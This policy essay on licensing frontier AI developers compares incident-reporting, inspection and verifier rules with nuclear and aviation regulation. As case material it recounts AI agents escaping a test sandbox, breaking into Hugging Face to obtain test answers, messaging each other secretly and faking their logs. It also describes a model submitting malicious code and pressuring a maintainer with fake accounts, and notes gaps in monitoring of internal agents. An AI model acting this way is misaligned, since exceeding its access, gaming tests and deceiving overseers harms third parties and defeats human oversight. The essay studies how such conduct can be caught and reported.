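Advocates of binding standards say that developers don't keep to their own frameworks. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) accuses all three leading developers of retreating from their safety promises, or finding ways around them, in the past two years. ARI gives no itemized list, so the claim is hard to check as a whole. ARI also says that no existing law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to deal adequately with the risks. That seems slightly overstated, since the FRONTIER Act would at least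 have verifiers judge adequacy at the largest companies.

In February 2026, for example, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. The company explained its reasons publicly, which is all the FRONTIER Act would have required at the time. Under a British-style license, an authority that had approved the pause commitment could have refused to let Anthropic remove it.

Anthropic has since changed other parts of its policy. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Before a new version took effect, an authority would want to know whether it made the thresholds stricter or looser.

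These risk reports are Anthropic's own estimates of the danger from its models, and outside reviewers have found that they don't fully support their conclusions. The February report rated the risk from automated research as very low, but METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded in its May review that the report didn't adequately support this rating. The August report raised the rating for the risk from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend, from "very low" to "low".

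METR's reviewers examined that rating in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and thought the report was far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing.

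If a model is safe mainly because it isn't very capable, the developer needs a new safety case when it trains a more capable one, and a license could require this. A developer working under its own framework has to notice for itself when it needs one, which may be difficult. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

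Still, self-written frameworks sometimes restrain developers. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI paused parts of its Astra model's development after the model crossed a "critical" cybersecurity threshold. After Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed this to a failure of operational security and problems with the models' alignment, and described changes the company had already made. In both cases, the company itself decided how much correction was enough.

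### Letting frameworks change

Developers can reasonably reply that a safety framework has to change as people learn more. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) calls the science of loss of control "nascent" and says there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful models might try to undermine human control. She adds that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on alignment tests. Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research have also saturated, meaning that models now score so well that the results no longer separate a dangerous model from a merely good one. A license that permanently required those same tests would be worse than useless, because passing them would look like evidence of safety.

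But this is an argument for revising frameworks, not for letting the developer revise them alone. Under a license, the developer would submit the old and new versions with its evidence, and the old limit would stay in force until the authority decided. A company that breaks a voluntary promise mostly risks embarrassment, whereas a licensed developer that kept revising its framework without approval would risk suspension or revocation.

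The authority would have the same gaps in scientific knowledge as the developers. It might reject a better test because it was unfamiliar, or approve a worse one because it came with an impressive report. It would be sensible to require the developer to run the old and new tests side by side for a while, and to say beforehand which results would make it stop. If the developer couldn't show that a looser limit was safe, it would have to keep the stricter one, which would give it a reason to pay for better tests.

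## Routine reports and incident notification

An authority that has approved a safety case needs to know when events contradict that case. Developers must file periodic reports on fixed dates, even if nothing has gone wrong, so that the authority can compare one quarter with the next. They must file incident notices within hours or days of an event, while the authority can still act on it.

Periodic reports matter most for models that developers use internally. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) expect these models to usually be more capable than the ones developers sell, and sometimes to run with fewer safeguards. The FRONTIER Act would have large developers send the Commerce Department a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use every three months, or on another agreed schedule.

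California's frontier AI law, SB 53, similarly requires developers to send summaries of "any assessment". *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, a page on the law from the state emergency office (Cal OES), lists these summaries separately from incident reports. However, a developer that makes no assessment has no summary to send. A license could instead require figures that exist whether or not the developer makes an assessment, such as how many agents run unsupervised and how often one has crossed a limit.

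### Deadlines and triggers

American nuclear operators report a serious event twice. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* requires them to telephone the Nuclear Regulatory Commission within hours, and the Code's *Licensee event report system* requires a written report within 60 days. The table compares these rules with the FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), two state laws and the EU's code of practice.

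| Rule | Deadline | What starts the clock | Events covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| US reactors, 10 CFR 50.72 | Call within 1 hour | Declaring an emergency, or departing from the plant's technical limits | Emergencies and authorized departures from the limits |
| | Call within 4 hours | The event | A shutdown the limits require, an unplanned emergency shutdown, or an event that prompts a news release |
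| | Call within 8 hours | The event | Seriously degraded safety barriers, or a dangerous condition nobody had analyzed |
| US reactors, 10 CFR 50.73 | Written report within 60 days | Discovery | Most of the above, plus other breaches of the technical limits |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | 72 hours, to the Commerce Department | Facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred | Unauthorized access to weights, loss of control, catastrophic harm, or dangerous deception of the developer |
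| | 24 hours, to law enforcement | Discovery | Any of these that puts life at imminent risk |
| | Every 3 months | The calendar | Summary of risks from internal use |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | 15 days | Awareness | Resisting shutdown, hiding from monitoring, loss of control, or unintended conduct that kills 10 people or costs $100 million |
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | Discovery | As in the FRONTIER Act, but weight theft and loss of control count only if someone is hurt |
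| | Every 3 months | The calendar | Summary of any assessment of risks from internal use |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | 72 hours | Learning of the incident, or facts that support a reasonable belief in it | Same definition as SB 53 |
| EU code of practice | 2 days | Awareness of the model's involvement | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| | 5 days | Same | Serious cybersecurity breach, including weight theft |
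| | 10 days | Same | A death |
| | 15 days | Same | Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment |

The reactor rules may change. According to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), the Commission is rewriting much of its rulebook, with final rules due well into 2027. Its new licensing framework for reactors, published in March 2026, still requires immediate notification (Code of Federal Regulations, *Immediate notification requirements for operating commercial nuclear plants*).

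The deadline for most nuclear notification calls runs from the event itself, which is reasonable for a control room staffed day and night. Under the AI rules, the deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident. That is fairer, but it favors a company with poor monitoring, which can go months without discovering anything and never be late. A license that used this approach would need a separate duty to look for incidents. It should also specify whose knowledge counts, because an engineer may notice odd network traffic weeks before a company lawyer agrees that it was an "incident".

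A short deadline is workable only if the report can be incomplete. A nuclear operator doesn't have to know the cause when it calls. It must pass on new findings as the event unfolds, including anything about the plant's behavior that it doesn't understand. The written report then gives the causes, the corrective action and any earlier similar events at the plant. Under the EU code, developers similarly submit an initial report, updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. SB 53 requires little more than a date and a short description, and Arnold and Llerena doubt that officials would learn much from this.

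The definitions also differ in how much harm they require. A nuclear operator must report a badly weakened barrier even if no radiation escapes. In California, a developer must report stolen model weights only if the theft results in death or injury. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, drops that requirement, which is an improvement. But it doesn't define "loss of control", so a developer would have to decide what the phrase means while facing a 72-hour reporting deadline.

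### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased research model could hack. It ran the test in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with some safeguards off to measure the models' full abilities. The agents exploited an unknown flaw in an internal software-storage system, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the test answers.

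The attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions, according to KQED. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found a message board that agents had set up, and about 700 joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. OpenAI said on July 21 that its models were responsible, and published its findings on August 26 in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI wrote that agents had been using the storage system to message one another since May, and had compromised it in early July, causing an outage.

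A California emergency official told legislators on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Because nobody was hurt, only the law's deception clause could have applied. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to elicit such behavior, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena thought in July that the event might meet parts of this definition but probably not all of it, and noted that nobody outside knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. After the official's statement, the evaluator METR found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which makes deception easier to show. A definition that depends on such facts can't work well as a reporting trigger, because the report is supposed to start the investigation that uncovers them. Fortune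 (2026) reported that OpenAI, which had opposed an earlier and stricter California bill, has since asked the state to strengthen SB 53.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition, so the result would probably be the same. The amended law doesn't take effect until January 2027 in any case.

Under the **FRONTIER Act**, OpenAI would probably have had to report the incident. Agents that escape isolation and attack another company are out of control by any ordinary meaning of the words, and the bill exempts tests only in its deception clause. If OpenAI had grounds to suspect its own models by July 16, the report would have been due on July 19. The bill doesn't define loss of control, so it is unclear whether the secret messages between agents in May would also have counted. If they did, the Commerce Department would have heard about them weeks before the attack, when a report would have been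 more useful.

The EU code is the clearest fit, because it lists cyberattacks among serious cybersecurity breaches and gives the developer five days to report one. Lawyers disagree about how far EU rules apply to a model that its developer has never put on the market, but OpenAI had already launched GPT-5.6 Sol to partners in June. In July, the EU had not yet begun enforcing its rules.

The reactor rules don't apply to AI, but an equivalent rule would treat the sandbox as a safety barrier and require a call within eight hours if it failed. OpenAI's detailed report came 36 days after it acknowledged the attack, within a 60-day limit. The same report also covered the messages in May, at least 87 days after they were sent.

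### The testing exclusion in the AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act is harder to apply. The agents pursued a goal OpenAI had not intended and subverted its monitoring, and the bill's definition of loss of control includes both. But the bill counts only events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and the bill requires it to take place in a controlled environment. The bill doesn't define "other structured testing" or require a controlled environment for it.

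OpenAI could therefore argue that everything its agents did was part of a structured test. The government could respond, more convincingly, that Hugging Face's servers were never part of any test, since Hugging Face had not agreed to be attacked. But the developer is the first to decide whether to file a report, and an ambiguous exclusion gives it a defensible reason not to.

The bill's second gap is that it applies only to a company that offers "such technology" to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Read strictly, this excludes a model the developer has never released, and even GPT-5.6 Sol, which could not have earned anything in 2025. Congress presumably doesn't intend this, and the Department of Homeland Security could fix it when it updates the definitions by rule.

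The nuclear rules have a better exclusion. An operator need not report an emergency shutdown if it "results from and is part of a pre-planned sequence during testing", but must report an unplanned shutdown triggered by a test. This distinction matters because the Chernobyl reactor exploded during a safety test. An AI license could exempt behavior that the test plan anticipated and that stayed inside the test environment. The developer would then have to report a model that escaped the test environment, but not every attempt to cheat inside it.

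### When an outside evaluator runs the model

In the same month, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted. In an October assessment, Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

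Every AI rule in the table puts the duty to report on the developer, but here the institute was operating the model and would normally learn of a problem first. Anthropic's reporting period would not start until somebody told it about the problem. The deception clauses in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act don't fit, because they cover deception of the developer and this model was deceiving a stranger. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, there would again be a question of whether the testing exclusion applies, and the institute has no revenue that would bring it under the bill. The FRONTIER Act lets members of the public submit incident reports, so the institute or the maintainer could have filed one voluntarily.

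A license could close this gap by letting a developer give outside evaluators access only if they agree to notify both the developer and the authority. A contract would bind private evaluators to this duty. An international authority has less power over a government institute, so the treaty would have to commit member states to the same duty for their own testers. The developer should still file its own report once it learns of the behavior, since it has the training records that might explain it.

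### The reason not to report

A developer that can lose its license over an incident has a strong reason to conceal it. Suppose a reported incident costs the company R, a concealed incident costs C if discovered, and the chance of discovery is p. A company that considers only money will report if R is less than p × C. If the authority revokes the license in both cases, R equals C, and concealment pays whenever p is below 1. If one concealed incident in five is discovered, reporting has to cost less than a fifth of what discovered concealment costs. Raising C doesn't help much when it already means the end of the business, so the authority has to lower R or raise p.

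An unreported incident is more likely to be discovered if someone outside the developer notices it. Hugging Face detected the attack on its own systems and disclosed it publicly, so OpenAI had little prospect of keeping it secret for long. An incident confined to the developer's own servers has no outside victim to report it. Arguably, an authority most needs to hear about these incidents, because they come before the harm. Whistleblower protections, such as those in SB 53, and on-site inspectors make discovery more likely.

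OpenAI's experience since July will not encourage other developers to volunteer information. The Pennsylvania Attorney General announced in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that a group of 15 states was seeking answers. California sued on November 16, alleging that OpenAI had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the affected organizations, and that every major developer faces the same problem.

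The lawsuit is at least as much about withholding information as about the break-in, so it doesn't show that companies get punished for candor. But a company lawyer reading it would probably advise saying less. Arnold and Llerena had warned in July that under voluntary reporting, companies that disclose draw more scrutiny than those that don't.

Japan's nuclear industry shows how a strict rule can encourage concealment. In 2002 TEPCO admitted that it had falsified inspection records for years, partly to hide cracks in reactor components. Japanese rules at the time had no standard for what size of crack was safe in an operating plant, so reporting even a harmless one could mean a long shutdown. The government introduced such a standard after the scandal.

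### How aviation and nuclear regulators protect honest reports

American pilots and air traffic controllers can report their own mistakes to NASA, which has run a confidential reporting system since 1976. NASA's analysts read each report and may telephone the person who filed it for details, then remove anything that identifies that person before adding the report to a database. If the Federal Aviation Administration learns of the violation some other way, it can still record the violation, but it will not fine or suspend someone who filed a report within 10 days. This protection applies only if the mistake was inadvertent and the person had a clean record for the previous five years, and it does not cover crimes or accidents.

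A separate program for airlines is a closer model for an AI developer. An airline can avoid a fine if it tells the agency about an inadvertent violation before the agency finds out, stops the violation at once and carries out a lasting fix at its own expense. The agency then checks the fix.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission takes a similar approach when it sets fines. An operator that finds a problem itself and corrects it promptly may pay nothing, while one that does neither may pay double the usual fine. The Commission is much harsher about concealment. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large cavity into the lid of the reactor vessel. The plant's operator later agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution and accepted that its employees had knowingly misled the Commission about inspections. An AI license could follow the same principle and make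 deliberate false reporting one of the grounds for revocation.

The best evidence that protecting people who report incidents leads to more reports comes from Denmark. In 2001 it made it an offense for air traffic controllers not to report incidents, and promised confidentiality and immunity to those who did. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. Dangerous events can hardly have risen sixtyfold in that time, so nearly all of the increase must have come from controllers reporting things they would previously have kept to themselves. The evidence that this improved safety is weaker, because although flying has become much safer since then, many other things improved too.

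The effect is less certain to carry over to AI. The Danish law protected individuals who feared for their jobs, while an AI license would have to protect companies with billions of dollars at stake. Anonymity is also hard to arrange when there may be only five or six licensees. Anyone who read an anonymous report of 700 agents attacking a model-hosting company would know whose agents they were.

More reports also mean more work for the authority. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission cut back reporting of events with little or no safety significance in *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000). An industry petition later sought to end immediate calls for all non-emergency events, and the Commission agreed to consider the idea in *Elimination of Immediate Notification Requirements for Nonemergency Events* (2021). An AI authority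 could put minor sandbox escapes in the quarterly report and keep urgent notices for serious ones. Most of the 80 events that California says OpenAI admitted could sensibly have gone in a quarterly table.

### What the two bills offer

The AI Kill Switch Act would make the department consider good-faith efforts and voluntary disclosure when it sets a fine. It also wouldn't count a trivial violation, or one caused by a technical defect, if the company corrected it within 30 days of discovering it. Both provisions are useful, but they apply only to violations of the bill, and an incident is not in itself a violation. A developer therefore gets some credit for admitting that it filed a report late, but none for filing on time.

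Reporting on time could still hurt the developer. Under the same bill, the department may order a shutdown once it determines that a covered incident has occurred, and an appeal doesn't pause the order. An honest report would give the department the basis for that determination. The requirement that the order be proportionate helps, but a developer would feel safer if the bill also required the department to prefer the mildest adequate measure when the company had reported promptly and contained the problem.

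The FRONTIER Act relies on confidentiality. Only officials who need to know could see the reports, and the yearly account to Congress would have to be anonymous and aggregated. But state attorneys general, who could sue for penalties, could opt in to receive incident reports. In aviation, by contrast, NASA receives pilots' reports because it can't punish anyone. California's law also keeps reports out of public records but lets officials share them with other parts of government, according to the text on Counsel Stack.

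An authority could give one office the reports and another the power to punish. The enforcement office could still act on an incident, but it would have to prove any recklessness from evidence other than the report. That would sometimes let a careless company off lightly. The authority would still need the power to order immediate repairs, since it can protect a company from punishment without leaving the hazard in place.

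### Notice to other countries

Autonomous agents can cause damage abroad as easily as at home. Mission Local cites a Reuters report that OpenAI agents hijacked a German website in May 2026, which was not disclosed until September. Under SB 53 and the incident-reporting provisions of the two US bills, notices go only to American officials. The EU's AI Act, as Arnold and Llerena point out, allows the exchange of confidential information with non-EU countries that sign suitable agreements, but it doesn't require it.

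Nuclear regulators learned the need for prompt notification from Chernobyl. The Soviet Union said nothing at first, and workers at a Swedish plant detected the fallout two days after the explosion. Five months later, governments adopted a convention that requires a state to notify others "forthwith" of an accident whose radiation could cross a border in harmful amounts. The convention sets no deadline in hours and doesn't cover near misses.

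The International Atomic Energy Agency also helps run a severity scale from 0 to 7, with each level roughly ten times as serious as the one below. Chernobyl and Fukushima were both rated 7. The scale covers failed safeguards as well as actual harm, so a near miss can rate as high as 3. The agency asks governments to report events at level 2 or above within 24 hours.

An AI scale would need the same feature, or the Hugging Face break-in would rate close to zero. Secret messages between agents inside a sandbox might rate 1, an escape onto the developer's own network 2, and an attack on another company 3, with higher levels for injuries, stolen weights and lasting loss of control. The boundaries would be partly arbitrary, and nobody has enough data to say that each step is ten times worse. But without a common scale, one country could call an event minor while its neighbor would treat it as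 an emergency, and the international authority could not compare licensees.

Sharing an incident's technical details is riskier than sharing its rating. The flaw that OpenAI's agents exploited was in commercial software that other companies also use. Sharing the details quickly would have helped those companies, but it would also have helped any government that wanted to break into them. Within a day, the authority could send all member states the date, the rating and the countries affected. It could give the technical details only to the victims and the software's maker until a fix was ready. The licensee should notify the international authority and its national regulator at the same time, because a government might otherwise withhold bad news about its leading developer.

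## Inspector access

Routine reports and incident notices contain only what the developer has noticed and decided to write down. To learn the rest, the licensing authority has to send inspectors, and the license has to require the developer to let them in. Nuclear power has two inspection systems, run by different bodies for different purposes, and an AI authority would probably need something from each.

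### Safety inspectors and safeguards inspectors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed its own safety inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s. These resident inspectors work full time at one plant for no more than seven years, and specialists visit from regional offices. The operator must give inspectors a rent-free, private office and "immediate unfettered access", equivalent to what its regular employees have. Inspectors need not give notice, and plant staff may not warn colleagues that one is coming. Workers can talk to inspectors in private, and the operator may not punish anyone for doing so. An operator that kept inspectors out would break federal rules, and the Commission could fine it or order the plant to shut down.

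Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) have the narrower job of checking that a country has not diverted nuclear material from civilian use to weapons. They don't judge whether a plant is safe. They measure samples and check seals and cameras to test the operator's accounts of its nuclear material. Under the standard agreement, they give a week's notice of a routine visit to most sites, and 24 hours' notice at sites with plutonium or more highly enriched uranium. Some visits are unannounced. A later agreement, the Additional Protocol, lets them into other places, usually with 24 hours' notice and sometimes with two hours'.

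The IAEA cannot force its way into a site. If a government refuses access, the agency's board can refer the country to the UN Security Council, as it did in 1993 after North Korea refused to open two suspected nuclear waste sites. The agency never carried out those inspections, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

The nuclear treaties also have a gap that would make AI inspections ineffective. As recognized nuclear-weapon states, the United States and China open only the civilian sites they choose to offer, and most of the leading AI developers are in those two countries.

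### What an AI inspector would need to see

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a model's final version shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late to catch problems during internal use or weaknesses in the company's monitoring, and that models can recognize that they are being tested. Apollo, which evaluates models for deceptive behavior, has an interest in wider access, but its point about timing is hard to dispute because one of the models behind the Hugging Face break-in was an unreleased research model.

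An inspector would therefore need to follow training runs in progress, through saved snapshots of the model, samples of its output and alerts from the monitoring system. In October, METR reported on a three-week test of the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents. The two testers found several ways for an agent to evade the system, and learned that it did not cover reinforcement learning runs (training by trial and reward) when the test began. An inspector who saw only the finished model would have had no reason to ask whether those runs were monitored.

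To check a developer's internal use of its AI, the inspector would need a list of the agents at work, their permissions and the records of what they did. Safety test results should come straight from the test system, before anyone edits them, and should include tests the developer abandoned. Otherwise a developer could run ten versions of a test and report only the best result. Security logs would show who had accessed the model weights and whether the six-monthly access checks had happened.

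Private conversations with staff matter because an inspector can't request a document they don't know exists. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees "help you find your blind spots".

### METR's team at Anthropic

METR's team at Anthropic is the closest thing in AI to a resident inspector. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced that the team had started to receive "employee-like access". Its six members work in company offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that METR publishes its own results and that Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can, however,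 require redactions.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), summarized in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), shows what such access can produce. The assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks. METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on training compute, headcount and the use of AI. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. By contrast, METR's October review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report had relied on the company's own text.

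Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose how much they depended on redacted material. Anthropic's reason is plausible, but readers have to take METR's word for much of the argument. Under a license, the authority would read the unredacted version.

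No law requires Anthropic to keep the team. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) objected in September that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had over it. The terms announced a month later gave METR more freedom to publish but did not make it a regulator.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give each organization's terms. Mowshowitz (2026) collects the terms for METR and Goodfire in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

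| Arrangement | Scope | Right to publish | Redaction | How it can end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments across the company | METR publishes, with no company veto | Anthropic can remove non-public information | Anthropic could withdraw access |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert controls, and whether OpenAI would notice | Two reports | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential details, but not a finding just because it is unfavorable | Expires after four months |
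| METR at OpenAI | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR publishes | OpenAI can remove confidential details | OpenAI could decline further work; a second assessment has only preliminary agreement |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | One report, on released models only | OpenAI can ask to remove non-public information | Expires after six weeks; a follow-up is planned |
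| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals during training | Some findings; the main readers are OpenAI's researchers | OpenAI can remove confidential details | OpenAI could decline further work |

OpenAI can also ask the assessors to delay publication. These terms fall short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman promised in September, and Transluce itself rejects that description. Von Arx told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This is nearly the opposite of the nuclear rule, and it would discourage the worried engineers an inspector most needs to meet. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak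 to others, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

Apollo also cannot publish what it hears from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This guards against publishing gossip as fact, and Apollo may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. The ban on Transluce publishing results about internal-only models is harder to defend, because the public has no other way to learn about those models. Transluce's unredacted findings will go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but no government is entitled to see them.

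### Licensed verifiers under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require the very largest developers to give their licensed outside verifier "timely access upon request" to unredacted records, systems and staff. The developer could impose narrowly tailored security rules, and the verifier would have to describe any material limit on its access in its report. Refusing access could cost the developer up to $1 million a day.

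The verifier sends each six-monthly report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't edit it first. If new information overturns an earlier favorable finding, the verifier must send a further report within seven days. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. Access on request is weaker than a resident inspector's access, because the verifier has to know what to ask for, and each request shows the developer what the verifier is investigating.

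A verifier can lose its license for lacking independence or having a bad plan. The Under Secretary must also revoke it if the verifier breaches its other duties, if technology has made its methods obsolete, or if models it verified pose unacceptable risk. The last ground doesn't apply if the verifier reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix but the developer failed to act. Because the bill shields verifiers from most lawsuits over a catastrophe, the license is the main thing they stand to lose.

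That exception gives a verifier a good reason to report bad news about its client, but also a reason to report every conceivable doubt, which could obscure the serious ones. The obsolescence ground could be hard to apply because, for some risks, there may be no better method to switch to. If there were only two or three verifiers, officials might hesitate to revoke a verifier's license because doing so could leave a developer uninspected for months.

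### Trade secrets and espionage

Developers have reason to worry about inspectors learning their methods, especially when the same organization also visits their rivals. METR, for example, now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. The usual safeguard is an on-site reading room, where inspectors read sensitive documents on the developer's machines and take nothing away without a check. The U.S. House of Representatives bill allows developers to require on-premises review and to restrict note-taking and copying during its yearly compliance audits.

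But if the developer decides which notes may leave, it can hold back embarrassing ones. A license could let the inspector send disputed notes to the authority under seal. The bill does something similar for verifiers' published reports. Officials can challenge an overbroad redaction, and the Under Secretary then has 30 days to review it against the full text.

Espionage is the more serious objection. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to public AI models in March, and that others had probed its systems in May and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but an organization that holds several developers' secrets will keep attracting such attempts. Governments may also misuse inspections. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the UN's weapons inspectors in Iraq as cover for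 eavesdropping.

Inspectors don't need a copy of the weights, since they can query a model through the developer's own interface. A government could reject individual inspectors, as governments already can with the IAEA, provided it couldn't keep rejecting them indefinitely. Cooling-off periods could keep an inspector from moving straight to a competitor. These precautions are straightforward, but inspectors would still remember what they learned from months of reading about training methods.

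It would make sense to divide the work between national and international inspectors, as the nuclear industry does. National inspectors with security clearances could have full access to the company. International inspectors could have a narrower right to confirm what a country and its developers had declared, using checks that reveal little else. The international authority would then have to trust the national inspectors on most safety questions, which is a real drawback if their government wants its leading developer to win.

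### Who pays the inspectors

An inspector who depends on the developer for money has a reason to be lenient. According to Bot Mutiny, METR took no payment for its work at Anthropic, although Anthropic provided free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. Transluce is not accepting payment either, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and must approve its staff. Goodfire's independence is less clear. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks like contract work, and repeats a report that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

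Inspectors who refuse fees can still have conflicts of interest. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

Under the FRONTIER Act, each of the largest developers would choose its own verifier from those with licenses, so a verifier known to be strict might find few clients. The bill forbids developers to tie payment to the result of the yearly compliance audit, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. The nuclear system is better. Operators pay fees to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that cover much of the cost of inspection, but the Commission hires the inspectors and decides where they work, so an operator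 cannot dismiss them. An AI authority could do the same, and could rotate its inspectors so that they did not become too friendly with the people they inspect.

### Finding enough qualified people

Few inspectors would be needed. Six for each of six licensees would be 36 people, far fewer than the American nuclear program employs. But they would need to understand how to train the most capable models, and the companies they inspected could offer them much higher pay. Under the FRONTIER Act, the duty to hire a verifier begins up to a year after the Commerce Department licenses the first verifier with room for a client, so the duty would never begin if no qualified organization applied.

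Money is available for some of this work. METR reported in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. An authority could also borrow staff from national AI institutes and use AI models to search logs that are too long for a team of six to read. It should use a different developer's model for at least part of that search, in case the inspected model misreports evidence about itself.

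Even competent on-site inspectors can miss a lot. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had resident inspectors at Davis-Besse the whole time the cavity in the reactor lid was growing. Rust had been clogging filters in the reactor building for about three years before anyone found the cavity. An AI license that relied on a few generalist inspectors would need visiting specialists as well.

It is also unclear what the inspectors would measure. Cotra thinks talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because developers don't yet make structured, standardized claims about risk that anyone could confirm or refute. Apollo's work at OpenAI is a useful start, since it examines four stated claims, one of which is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. A license could require every developer to provide a similar list of claims.

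### Technical checks of declared activity

Inspectors can make some checks without access to trade secrets. They could count the chips at a declared data center and compare their capacity with the work in the developer's records. Suppose the site has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and that training uses 40 percent of this capacity. Training would then run at 4 × 10^19 operations a second and reach the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10^26 operations in about 29 days. If the records didn't account for a month of the chips' use, that would be enough time to train a frontier model.

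A more demanding check would confirm how the developer trained a particular model. During training, the developer would save snapshots of the weights at regular intervals and give the inspector a digital fingerprint of each one, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The inspector would later pick some intervals at random and have a trusted computer inside the developer's building repeat the training between one snapshot and the next. The computer would report only whether the results matched the saved snapshots.

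If the developer had falsified a share f of the intervals, repeating k intervals chosen at random would expose it with probability 1 − (1 − f)^k. With 5 percent falsified, 45 repeats give about a 90 percent chance of detection. For a run of 1,000 intervals, this takes 4.5 percent of the original computation, which is expensive for a large run. Training also doesn't repeat exactly, because chips round numbers slightly differently depending on the order of the calculations. Inspectors therefore have to allow small differences, and a dishonest developer could try to hide a change within them.

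A match would show that the declared training produced the declared model, but not that the model was safe. Records of what a model did after training are even less reliable, because agents can tamper with their own logs, as OpenAI's agents did in July. Inspectors would need logs that the agents could not change.

### Sites nobody declared

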